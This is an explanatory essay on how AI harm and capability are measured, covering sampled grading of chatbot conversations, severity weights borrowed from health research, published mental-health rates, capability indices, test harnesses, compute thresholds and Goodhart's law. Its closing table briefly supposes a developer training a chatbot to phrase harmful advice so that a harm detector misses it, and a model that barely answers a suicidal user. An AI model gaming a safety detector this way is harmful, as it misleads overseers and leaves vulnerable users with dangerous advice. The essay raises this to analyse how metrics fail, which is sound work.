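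People who read the same case often disagree about how bad it is. Vei and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues' finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports were incomplete. Specialists disagree even when they have the full text. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether the model's replies to people in distress were desirable.

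Whether 71 per cent agreement is good depends on how many replies were desirable. If half were, two clinicians who guessed at random in those proportions would agree 50 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent were, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time, so 71 per cent would be hardly better than guessing. A five-level severity scale gives people more ways to disagree than a two-way choice.

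### Defining the harm and counting the people exposed

An alternative is to start from the people who use a system and look for harm among them. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that acts as a companion, and a regulator worries that it draws some users away from their friends. (The service and its figures are invented.)

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* describes four stages, taken from earlier work, for turning a concern like this into a score. Researchers identify the broad concept in its setting, define it explicitly and break it into measurable parts, write procedures for scoring cases, and apply them to data. The second stage is the easiest to skip. "Unhealthy attachment" could mean that a user thinks about the chatbot constantly, feels distressed without it or stops seeing friends. The regulator might settle on "a lasting loss of contact with friends or family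 that would not have happened without the chatbot". That loss harms the user, but it also harms others, such as an elderly father whose daughter stops visiting, and the regulator has to decide whether to count them.

A definition needs to fit the service. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate language-model systems for demeaning or unfair portrayals of social groups. All 12 had rejected publicly available measures that were not specific enough to their needs. One had examined a dataset for detecting gender bias and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Another participant's difficulty was interpreting results, because "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Interviews with 12 volunteers cannot show how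 common these difficulties are. A regulator can avoid the difficulty of interpreting scores by deciding in advance which ones would lead to action.

The next step is to measure exposure. The number of registered users is a poor measure if most of them have left, and average use can hide the people at greatest risk. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports, from OpenAI's first account of teenage use, both that average and that fewer than 2 per cent of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. If harm rises steeply with long sessions, the share of teenagers who have them is more informative than the average. The companion company should therefore report how many people fall into each band of use and estimate the rate of harm in each.

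### Grading a random sample

Nobody can read every conversation, so companies use automated detectors to flag the worrying ones. Grading only the flagged conversations would hide whatever the detector misses. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across many messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations.

A better design samples both the conversations that the detector flags and those it doesn't. Suppose it flags 2,000 of a million conversations. Graders read 500 of these, chosen at random, and find 300 real cases, which implies about 1,200 among the 2,000. They also read a random 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations and find 3 more cases, which implies that the detector missed about 300. The estimated total is therefore about 1,500.

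The detector therefore seems to find 80 per cent of cases, but that figure is based on three conversations. The 95 per cent interval for the number of missed cases is about 60 to 870, so the detector might find anywhere from 58 to 95 per cent of cases. The graders would have to read many more ordinary conversations to narrow this range.

Detectors can also work better for some groups than for others. *Toward Valid Measurement* cites evidence that automated measures of toxic language flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, because they didn't account for culture and dialect. The company should check its detector separately for different languages and user groups.

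Each level needs a description that graders can apply. Level 1 might mean that a user cancels occasional plans because of the chatbot, level 2 that the user stops seeing most friends for at least a month, and level 3 that the user loses contact with nearly everyone. Two people should grade each conversation without seeing each other's grades, and the company should publish how often they agree. The graders should also record how long the harm lasts, since a month without friends is different from two years.

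### Vulnerability and what would have happened anyway

The same conversation can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI chatbot, estimates that the user showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. It treats vulnerability as a factor that can amplify harm and reports it separately from the harm.

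Keeping grades and vulnerability scores separate also prevents double counting. If graders know that a user became isolated for a year, the grade already includes the effect of that person's vulnerability, and multiplying it by a vulnerability score would count that effect again. If graders see only a transcript, they don't know how the user fared, so adjusting for vulnerability makes sense. The best adjustment would come from data on how often people with and without a particular vulnerability suffer the harm after similar conversations.

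Lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so some users would have lost touch with their friends without it. The most convincing way to allow for this is a randomised trial. The company could give 10,000 new users the usual product and 10,000 others a version without the companion features, then ask both groups about their social lives six months later. If 5 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second had lost contact with most of their friends, the companion features would account for one percentage point, or 100 of the 500 cases in the first group. A raw count would therefore exaggerate their effect fivefold. Even with 20,000 people, the estimate would be imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

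The difference between the groups is a net figure, so if the features isolated 200 people and helped 100 others rebuild friendships, the trial would show only 100 extra cases. A regulator who does not think one person's new friendships cancel another's isolation would need a trial that tracked people's social contacts from the start, and even that would not identify exactly which users the features had harmed. A trial is unacceptable where the suspected harm is grave, such as suicide. Researchers would instead have to compare similar people with different access to the product, for example before and after a feature reaches their country. This leaves more room for hidden differences between the people compared.

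### How far the comparison with habitat works

For each level of severity, the regulator now has most of what it needs for a score:

harm = people exposed × extra rate of harm × duration × severity weight

The total is the sum of the levels. The formula resembles England's area-condition metric, with people in place of hectares and severity in place of habitat quality. Multiplication makes sense in both cases because the result should be zero when a habitat has no area or a service exposes nobody.

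But unlike hectares, the groups of people exposed to different AI systems overlap. One person may use four chatbots, so adding up the chatbots' users counts that person four times, and it may be impossible to tell which chatbot contributed to a breakdown. An ecologist also gives each parcel of land a single habitat type, while one user can suffer several harms at once. Finally, an ecologist can return to a field the next summer, but harm from a chatbot usually happens after the user has closed the app, when the company can't see it.

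Choosing whom to count is harder than drawing a boundary around a field. An image generator may do its users no harm while seriously harming the people shown in its fake pornographic pictures. For that harm, the number of users measures how many people can cause it, and the exposed population is everyone whose photograph those users might obtain.

Harm may not grow in proportion to exposure. If a chatbot gives one voter in a million a false polling date, the election result will almost certainly be unaffected. If it gives the same date to one voter in five, it could change the result, so the damage to the election could be far more than 200,000 times as great. A score that adds up harms to individuals would miss most of that damage.

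The largest difference is that harm to one person can't be offset by benefits to others. A developer in England can make up for the loss of one habitat with another, but a company that drives one customer to despair doesn't repair that harm by making two others happier. A harm score can be calculated in the same way as biodiversity units without allowing such offsets.

### Borrowing severity weights from health research

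The proxy still needs a method for setting its severity weights, which act as exchange rates between levels of harm. Health researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. The Global Burden of Disease studies, which estimate how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, give each condition a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (a state equivalent to death). This lets them combine conditions as different as deafness and depression. If a thousand people live for six months with a condition that has a weight of 0.2, they lose 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 years of healthy life.

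For the 2010 round, Salomon and colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people in five countries and online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which person was healthier. The researchers inferred the distance between two conditions from how often respondents disagreed. Under the usual statistical model, two conditions are half a standard deviation apart if 69 per cent of people consider one worse, and a whole standard deviation apart if 84 per cent do.

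These distances do not measure how bad any condition is compared with death. To make that comparison, the researchers asked some respondents to choose between two health programmes, one that prevented 1,000 rapid deaths and one that prevented a larger number of cases of a lifelong but non-fatal illness. If respondents are evenly divided when the second programme prevents 5,000 cases, the illness has a weight of roughly 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

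A regulator could copy both parts. It would describe pairs of people whom AI had harmed, such as a woman who lost a month's wages to an automated scam and a student who stopped seeing his friends, and ask which person had been harmed more. It would then ask how many cases of one harm would be as bad as a thousand cases of the other. For minor harms, a familiar loss such as a month's wages might be a better reference point than death, which would require people to think about enormous ratios. The regulator should question both people who have suffered these harms and people who have only read about them, and publish both sets of weights if they differ.

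Critics of disability weights have found problems that would also affect weights for AI harms. Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, argues that "healthier" has no clear meaning in the survey questions and that the researchers overstated the agreement between countries. A blind woman may be in excellent health and still have lost a great deal. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in earlier rounds, which used different questions, to about 0.2 in 2010. Small changes in wording matter too. When the researchers later revised the description of complete hearing loss, its weight rose from about 0.03 to about 0.2.

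Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, also object on ethical grounds that the method values a year of a disabled person's life less than a year of anyone else's, which could count against treatments that keep disabled people alive. An AI harm index would have a similar fault if it scored harm by lost wages, because the same scam would count for less when it ruined someone poor. These criticisms are good reasons to test several wordings and report how much the results change.

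### Checking the score against something better

Before anyone relies on the score, the regulator needs a criterion measure. For the companion chatbot, researchers could interview a random sample of users and, with permission, their friends or relatives, once when the users join and again six months later. They could check whether users with high scores had lost contact, and whether contact had changed when the score changed. They would need to finalize the weights and the detector before seeing these results, and repeat the check in another country.

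OpenAI's October 2025 figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. The company estimated that its latest update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of inadequate responses to challenging mental health conversations by 65 per cent in real use. On its automated test of hard cases, the failure rate fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent. Clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesirable responses than from GPT-4o, but that is an older model, so their figure is not directly comparable with the other two. A company that reported only the automated result would show a larger improvement than one that reported the estimate from real use.

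All three figures describe the model's output. A criterion measure for harm would also have to cover what happened to the people who read that output.

### Two invented services

Even with a sound definition, the result can depend on how people report it. In an invented example, service A has 10 million users and harms 0.1 per cent of them at severity 2. Service B has 1 million users and harms 0.5 per cent of them at severity 3. For simplicity, every harm lasts equally long and would not have happened without the service.

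| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Total points, severities 2 and 3 | **20,000** | 15,000 |
| Points per 1,000 users | 2 | **15** |
| Total points if the severities score 3 and 10 | 30,000 | **50,000** |
| Total points that the detectors record | 10,000 | **13,500** |

Service A does more harm in total, but B does seven and a half times as much harm per user. A health ministry with money to reduce harm at only one service might choose A, while a parent choosing between them should be more wary of B. Both comparisons are valid, so a report should give both.

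The third row of points keeps the order of severity but changes the scores from 2 and 3 to 3 and 10. Now B does more harm in total as well. Because A harms twice as many people, B does more total harm whenever a case at B is more than twice as bad as a case at A. If a survey puts that ratio somewhere between 1.3 and 2.6, nobody knows which service does more harm in total, though B is worse per user throughout that range.

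In the last row, A's detector finds half of the cases and B's finds 90 per cent. The recorded totals are 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 for A and 4,500 × 3 = 13,500 for B, so A looks better because it has the poorer detector. If the 10,000 and 5,000 people were instead only those the detectors had found, the true numbers would be 20,000 and about 5,560, and the totals 40,000 and about 16,700. The correction is simple once someone has measured what share of cases each detector misses, which requires people to read conversations the detector did not flag.

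The company should therefore publish a range for the total that combines the uncertainties about missed cases, the product's effect and the weights. It should also publish the number of people harmed at each severity level, so a reader with different weights can recalculate the total.

### Published rates and what outsiders can check

Real figures of this kind are scarce, but OpenAI published estimates for three kinds of conversation in October 2025. The last column applies them to 900 million weekly users, a number OpenAI had passed by February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026).

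| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The rates are close to Service A's 0.1 per cent, but they measure something different. They count people who show signs of distress or attachment. Many of these people would have been distressed without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them. Because the categories overlap, between 0.15 and 0.37 per cent of users showed at least one of these signs in a given week. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people are counted in more than one week.

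The suicide column for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the column for messages also includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. It has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate, which is two thirds of the estimate for suicidal planning. Missed cases lower the estimate, so readers cannot tell from the published rates whether they are too high or too low.

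*Who's in Charge?* estimates that a user's view of reality had actually become distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, with a confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.052 per cent. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for a classifier that systematically misreads conversations, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

Its rates are also hard to compare with OpenAI's, because they are per conversation, not per person. The study found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Suppose every user has 20 conversations a week. If the severe cases occurred independently, 1.5 per cent of users would have at least one in a week. If they all came from users whose every conversation was severe, only 0.076 per cent would, about a twentieth as many.

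In August 2026, NPR multiplied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of the rate of suicidal planning by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. That calculation assumes the rate had not changed as the number of users grew. OpenAI cautioned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and detectors would change. If it published a rate of 0.10 per cent next year, readers could not tell whether a smaller share of users was in danger or the detector had become stricter. Running the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations would show how much the new detector had changed the rate.

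Outsiders can repeat the multiplication, but they would need access to the conversations to check the rates. They can more easily test how the product behaves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. Testers used more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent to explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert.

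OpenAI disputed the result. According to The Indian Express, the company said linked accounts and alerts can take hours to become active, and much of the testing might therefore have finished too early. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the test, replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Other testers can settle a dispute like this by leaving new accounts linked for a week before they begin.

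Test accounts cannot show how many real teenagers have such conversations, however many accounts are used, and neither can a company's own test scores. On OpenAI's test of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave adequate responses 91 per cent of the time. But OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to go wrong, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It would therefore be wrong to estimate 45 inadequate responses per million messages by multiplying the 9 per cent of failures by the 0.05 per cent of messages that showed signs of suicidal thinking.

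Newer results have the same limitation. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed safety policies in about 99 per cent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. Independent researchers have also found that newer models respond more safely. To estimate the rate of harm, researchers would have to grade a random sample of real conversations and find out how the people in them fared.

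## Do weighted indices of AI capability measure capability?

Harm from AI often leaves no record, but capability is easy to sample, because anyone can give a model a thousand questions and count the right answers. Combining the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index that derives each benchmark's weight from the test results, while Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses the weights for its index itself.

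### Estimating ability from benchmark results

A single benchmark is informative only for a while. Early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100 per cent, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

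expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The curve is steeper when the questions vary less in difficulty, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

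The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 2. The first three abilities are Ho and colleagues' estimates.

| Model | Ability | Expected score, slope 4 | Expected score, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 59% | 52% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 93% | 66% |
| An imaginary successor | 3.65 | 99.9% | 84% |

The steep benchmark separates the first three models well but is almost useless for the fourth. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for someone writing 1,000 questions. Questions of similar difficulty make a benchmark sensitive within a narrow range, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range but leave few at each level, so the results are noisier.

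The same formula can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and model X scores 88 per cent on the first and 27 per cent on the second. Solving the formula for ability puts X 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the second's, so the second is 3 units harder. Model Y took only the first benchmark and scored 73 per cent, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below X. Model Z took only the second and scored 50 per cent, which puts it at that benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit above X. Z is therefore 2 units more able than Y.

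Ho and colleagues' software does this for every model at once. It adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they fixed both by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's public index uses 41 benchmarks and a different scale, on which GPT-5 mini at medium effort is at about 142. According to Epoch AI, that model scores 78 per cent on a mock mathematics competition and 19 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

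Nobody has to decide how important each benchmark is, and a saturated benchmark automatically loses influence because, at the top of the steep curve, a large change in a model's ability hardly changes its predicted score. But the choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any questions. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The same fault gave the environment a third of the weight in the index of Sustainable Development Goals described earlier.

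### Is there one ability to measure?

The formula assumes that a single number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false, but the approximation is useful. Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation, and among those with more than 25 they explained 71 per cent. The errors had a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A separate analysis cited by Ho and colleagues found a second dimension in similar data, which its author called "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

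A good fit shows that benchmark results are correlated, but what they have in common may not be the ability to do useful work. Every benchmark might omit the same part of that work, such as noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

The index is probably best at describing trends. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, the best fit placed the bend in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold increase they had required to declare an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. The bend alone would therefore be weak evidence, but the length of the tasks that models can complete,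 a separate measure, also began to grow faster in 2024.

### Choosing the weights

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version of its index, 5.0.1, from November 2026. The index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
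| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The machine-learning writer Raschka reports that the model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. With equal weights, the average is about 26. If knowledge work had 40 per cent of the weight and the other categories 20 per cent each, the total would be 29.0. If science had the 40 per cent instead, it would be 23.4. None of these totals is wrong, but a law firm and a physics laboratory should use different ones.

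These are nominal weights, which can differ from an indicator's real influence on the ranking. The way an indicator is scored also affects how much a gain on it adds to the index. AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, compares models' work to produce an Elo rating, as used in chess. Artificial Analysis converts the rating to a score from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, was about 85 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AA-Briefcase has a stated weight of 15 per cent, so under the current formula that lead adds 85 ÷ 2,000 × 15, or about 0.6 points, to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of the lead without changing the stated weight.

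### How revisions change the score

Artificial Analysis has to replace evaluations as models master them, and it used nine versions of its index in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points when it introduced version 4.1.1 in August. GPT-6 Astra entered that version at 61. On version 4.3, which followed in September, both models scored lower and their order reversed, with Astra at 53 and Opus 5 at 51.

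Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also grew. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, which summarizes the first results, describes the two models as performing similarly on the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 4 points ahead on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3. Most of these changes came within a week, so a newspaper could have reported either a minor update or a substantial advance, depending on the day.

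There were good reasons for the revisions. Version 4.2 dropped a set of science questions that the best models had saturated and added office projects and long documents. Version 4.3 replaced a set of command-line tasks with a harder one, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra scored 59.1 per cent and Sol 39.9. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a weight of 10 per cent, so it accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points between them. If Astra is much better at difficult tasks, the easier tests had understated its lead.

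Small changes to an index can matter too. Version 4.1.1 mainly changed the language models that grade the answers and one set of tasks. Most scores moved by less than a point, but one model gained 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between Astra and Opus 5.

A score on this index therefore needs a version number. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* now gives the model 57 points on a later version and recommends a newer release, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anyone who compared the published scores without accounting for the version would conclude that Astra had become worse and then partly recovered. Epoch's method handles new benchmarks better because it estimates a difficulty for each one, but its past scores can also change when new data are added to the fit. Ho and colleagues suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well.

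### One model, two harnesses

A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes the model each task and decides what it can remember between steps. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how few actions they need compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results published on the same day, one from each of two test harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features keep its hidden reasoning between steps and compress long conversations.

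| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the second harness and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the first harness at maximum effort. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had argued about five weeks earlier, in late July 2026, that the standard test understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness then in use deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the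 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its argument is good because its own products use the changed settings.

According to ARC Prize, a common harness compares models under equal conditions, while a developer's own harness shows what customers might get. A buyer should care more about the second, provided that the product really works that way, but it is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's score.

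Even a perfect score has limited meaning here. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, but the games have fixed rules and definite endings. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence.

### Training compute as a legal proxy

A regulator may want to identify powerful models before anyone has tested them. The European Union's AI Act relies on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing the risks it finds.

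Compute has practical advantages as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the estimate does not depend on a test harness or a choice of questions. Training at this scale is expensive, so the rule does not affect most small developers. More compute has also generally produced better models. Ho and colleagues checked this within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units of ability, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier.

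But recipes improve, and the central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today could be matched in two years with 10²⁵ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²³, far below the legal threshold. The estimate is very uncertain, since results for the three families ranged from no reduction to a fiftyfold one. Unless the true figure is near the bottom of that range, a fixed threshold will miss more and more models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

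Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable by about 0.56 units. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason through problems, and less into the initial stage, which uses most of the compute. Training compute also cannot account for differences that arise after training. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent, and all of them came from the same trained model.

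Defenders of the threshold reply that it only has to trigger scrutiny, so it doesn't need to measure capability accurately. A doctor can order a blood test for everyone over 50 without believing that they are all ill. If a model above the threshold is harmless, it will have undergone some unnecessary testing, and the Act lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

This is a good defence against false alarms, which further testing can correct. It is less effective against misses, because perhaps nobody will look closely at a capable model that falls below the threshold. Under the Act, the European Commission can designate such models on other grounds and change the threshold, but both remedies depend on someone noticing the missed models. It would therefore help if regulators also tested a sample of models below the threshold.

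### Do safety scores measure something else?

If more capable models score higher on a safety test, a company can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing". They used principal component analysis to extract a general capability score from ordinary benchmarks, then correlated it with models' results on safety benchmarks.

Scores on some of these tests had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements. At that correlation, capability accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in scores, leaving only 36 per cent for everything else, including random error. Other tests were much less closely correlated with capability, and on a test of dangerous knowledge the more capable models looked less safe.

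Even among measures of calibration, the choice of formula affected how closely the score tracked capability. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, takes the squared gap between a model's confidence and the result, so it also improves when the model gets more answers right. It tracked capability very closely, while a measure of calibration error alone tracked it only weakly.

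When scores on a safety test correlate highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research caused the improvement. Better evidence would come from comparing models of similar capability, or the same model before and after a safety measure. The correlation does not prove that the test is invalid, because more capable models might really be more truthful, which would benefit users.

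The models in that study are old, but Desai and colleagues' 2026 results for the bias test BBQ, described earlier, show that the problem persists.

Some of the overlap is now built into capability indices. Artificial Analysis gives 5 per cent of its index to avoiding hallucination (giving a made-up answer instead of "I don't know"). In AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks a guardrail gets no credit for the task. Rewarding these is sensible, but a correlation between this index and a test of honesty would be partly circular, like the agreement between England's biodiversity metric and the plants that help to define its habitats.

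In December 2026 Artificial Analysis announced a separate Safety Index, which rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. The scores come from four public tests and a new one that tries common tricks for getting around refusals. Including harmless requests stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything. More capable models might still score higher merely because they understand the requests better, which anyone could check by repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation.

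### Do index scores predict real work?

The closest thing to a criterion measure in Ho and colleagues' paper is the *time horizon* developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes at a given rate of success. They fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models with known time horizons and kept the rest to check it. Ability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

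time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

This gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The index did better than most single benchmarks. The median share explained was 62 per cent among the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97 per cent, but that figure is based on only about ten models.

This is convergent evidence, but it is easy to overrate. Both measures rise with a model's release date, and two things that grow over time will correlate even if they have little else in common. Among children aged two to twelve, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well, but it doesn't predict which of two ten-year-olds knows more words. To test whether the index can distinguish between current models, researchers would have to compare models released at about the same time. The time horizon is also measured on test tasks, and Ho and colleagues warn that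 benchmarks often lack realism and cover only part of economically useful work.

The newest evaluations imitate work more closely. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in simulated business software such as e-mail, spreadsheets and customer records. Models with the same index score can differ on these tasks in ways that would matter to a company automating its invoices. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 points on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra completed every objective without breaking a guardrail in 41.6 per cent of the AutomationBench-AA tasks, compared with 32.1 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did better on the longer office projects.

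The way the index scores tasks also affects whether it measures capability. With partial credit, Astra scored 68.5 per cent, but an employer may find a half-finished payroll worse than one nobody has started.

Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for individual professions that weight capabilities by how often they appear in each profession's tasks. In finance and accounting, office projects have 30 per cent of the weight and business knowledge 25 per cent. Weighting by frequency improves the coverage of each index, but frequency is an imperfect guide to importance, because an important task such as detecting fraud may come up only once in an accountant's career.

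An employer could settle the matter for itself with a trial on its own work. It would assign tasks at random to two models and have staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the true success rates were 41.6 and 32.1 per cent, it would need about 400 tasks for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

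## Why does optimising a proxy undermine its meaning?

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell, who arguably had the idea first, warned that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the statistic and the activity it monitors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with the later, familiar wording about measures and targets, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

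Goodhart's law, in both Goodhart's and Strathern's versions, describes what happens to a measure when it becomes a target. It does not specify whether progress towards the underlying goal will continue, stop or reverse as people raise the score.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relation between a metric and a goal. The table's examples are invented and concern a score for the harm a chatbot does.

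| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise ("regressional") | Choosing the best score also means choosing a favourable error | A company tests 1,000 versions and releases the one with the fewest flagged conversations, which was partly lucky |
| Extreme values ("extremal") | The best scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked the relation | Shorter replies usually contain less bad advice, but the version with the best score barely answers a suicidal user |
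| Broken causal links ("causal") | Someone changes the metric by a route that does not lead to the goal | The company hides its complaint form, and complaints fall |
| Adversarial response | Someone with different aims exploits the metric | A developer that needs a good score for a licence trains its model to give the same bad advice in words the detector misses |

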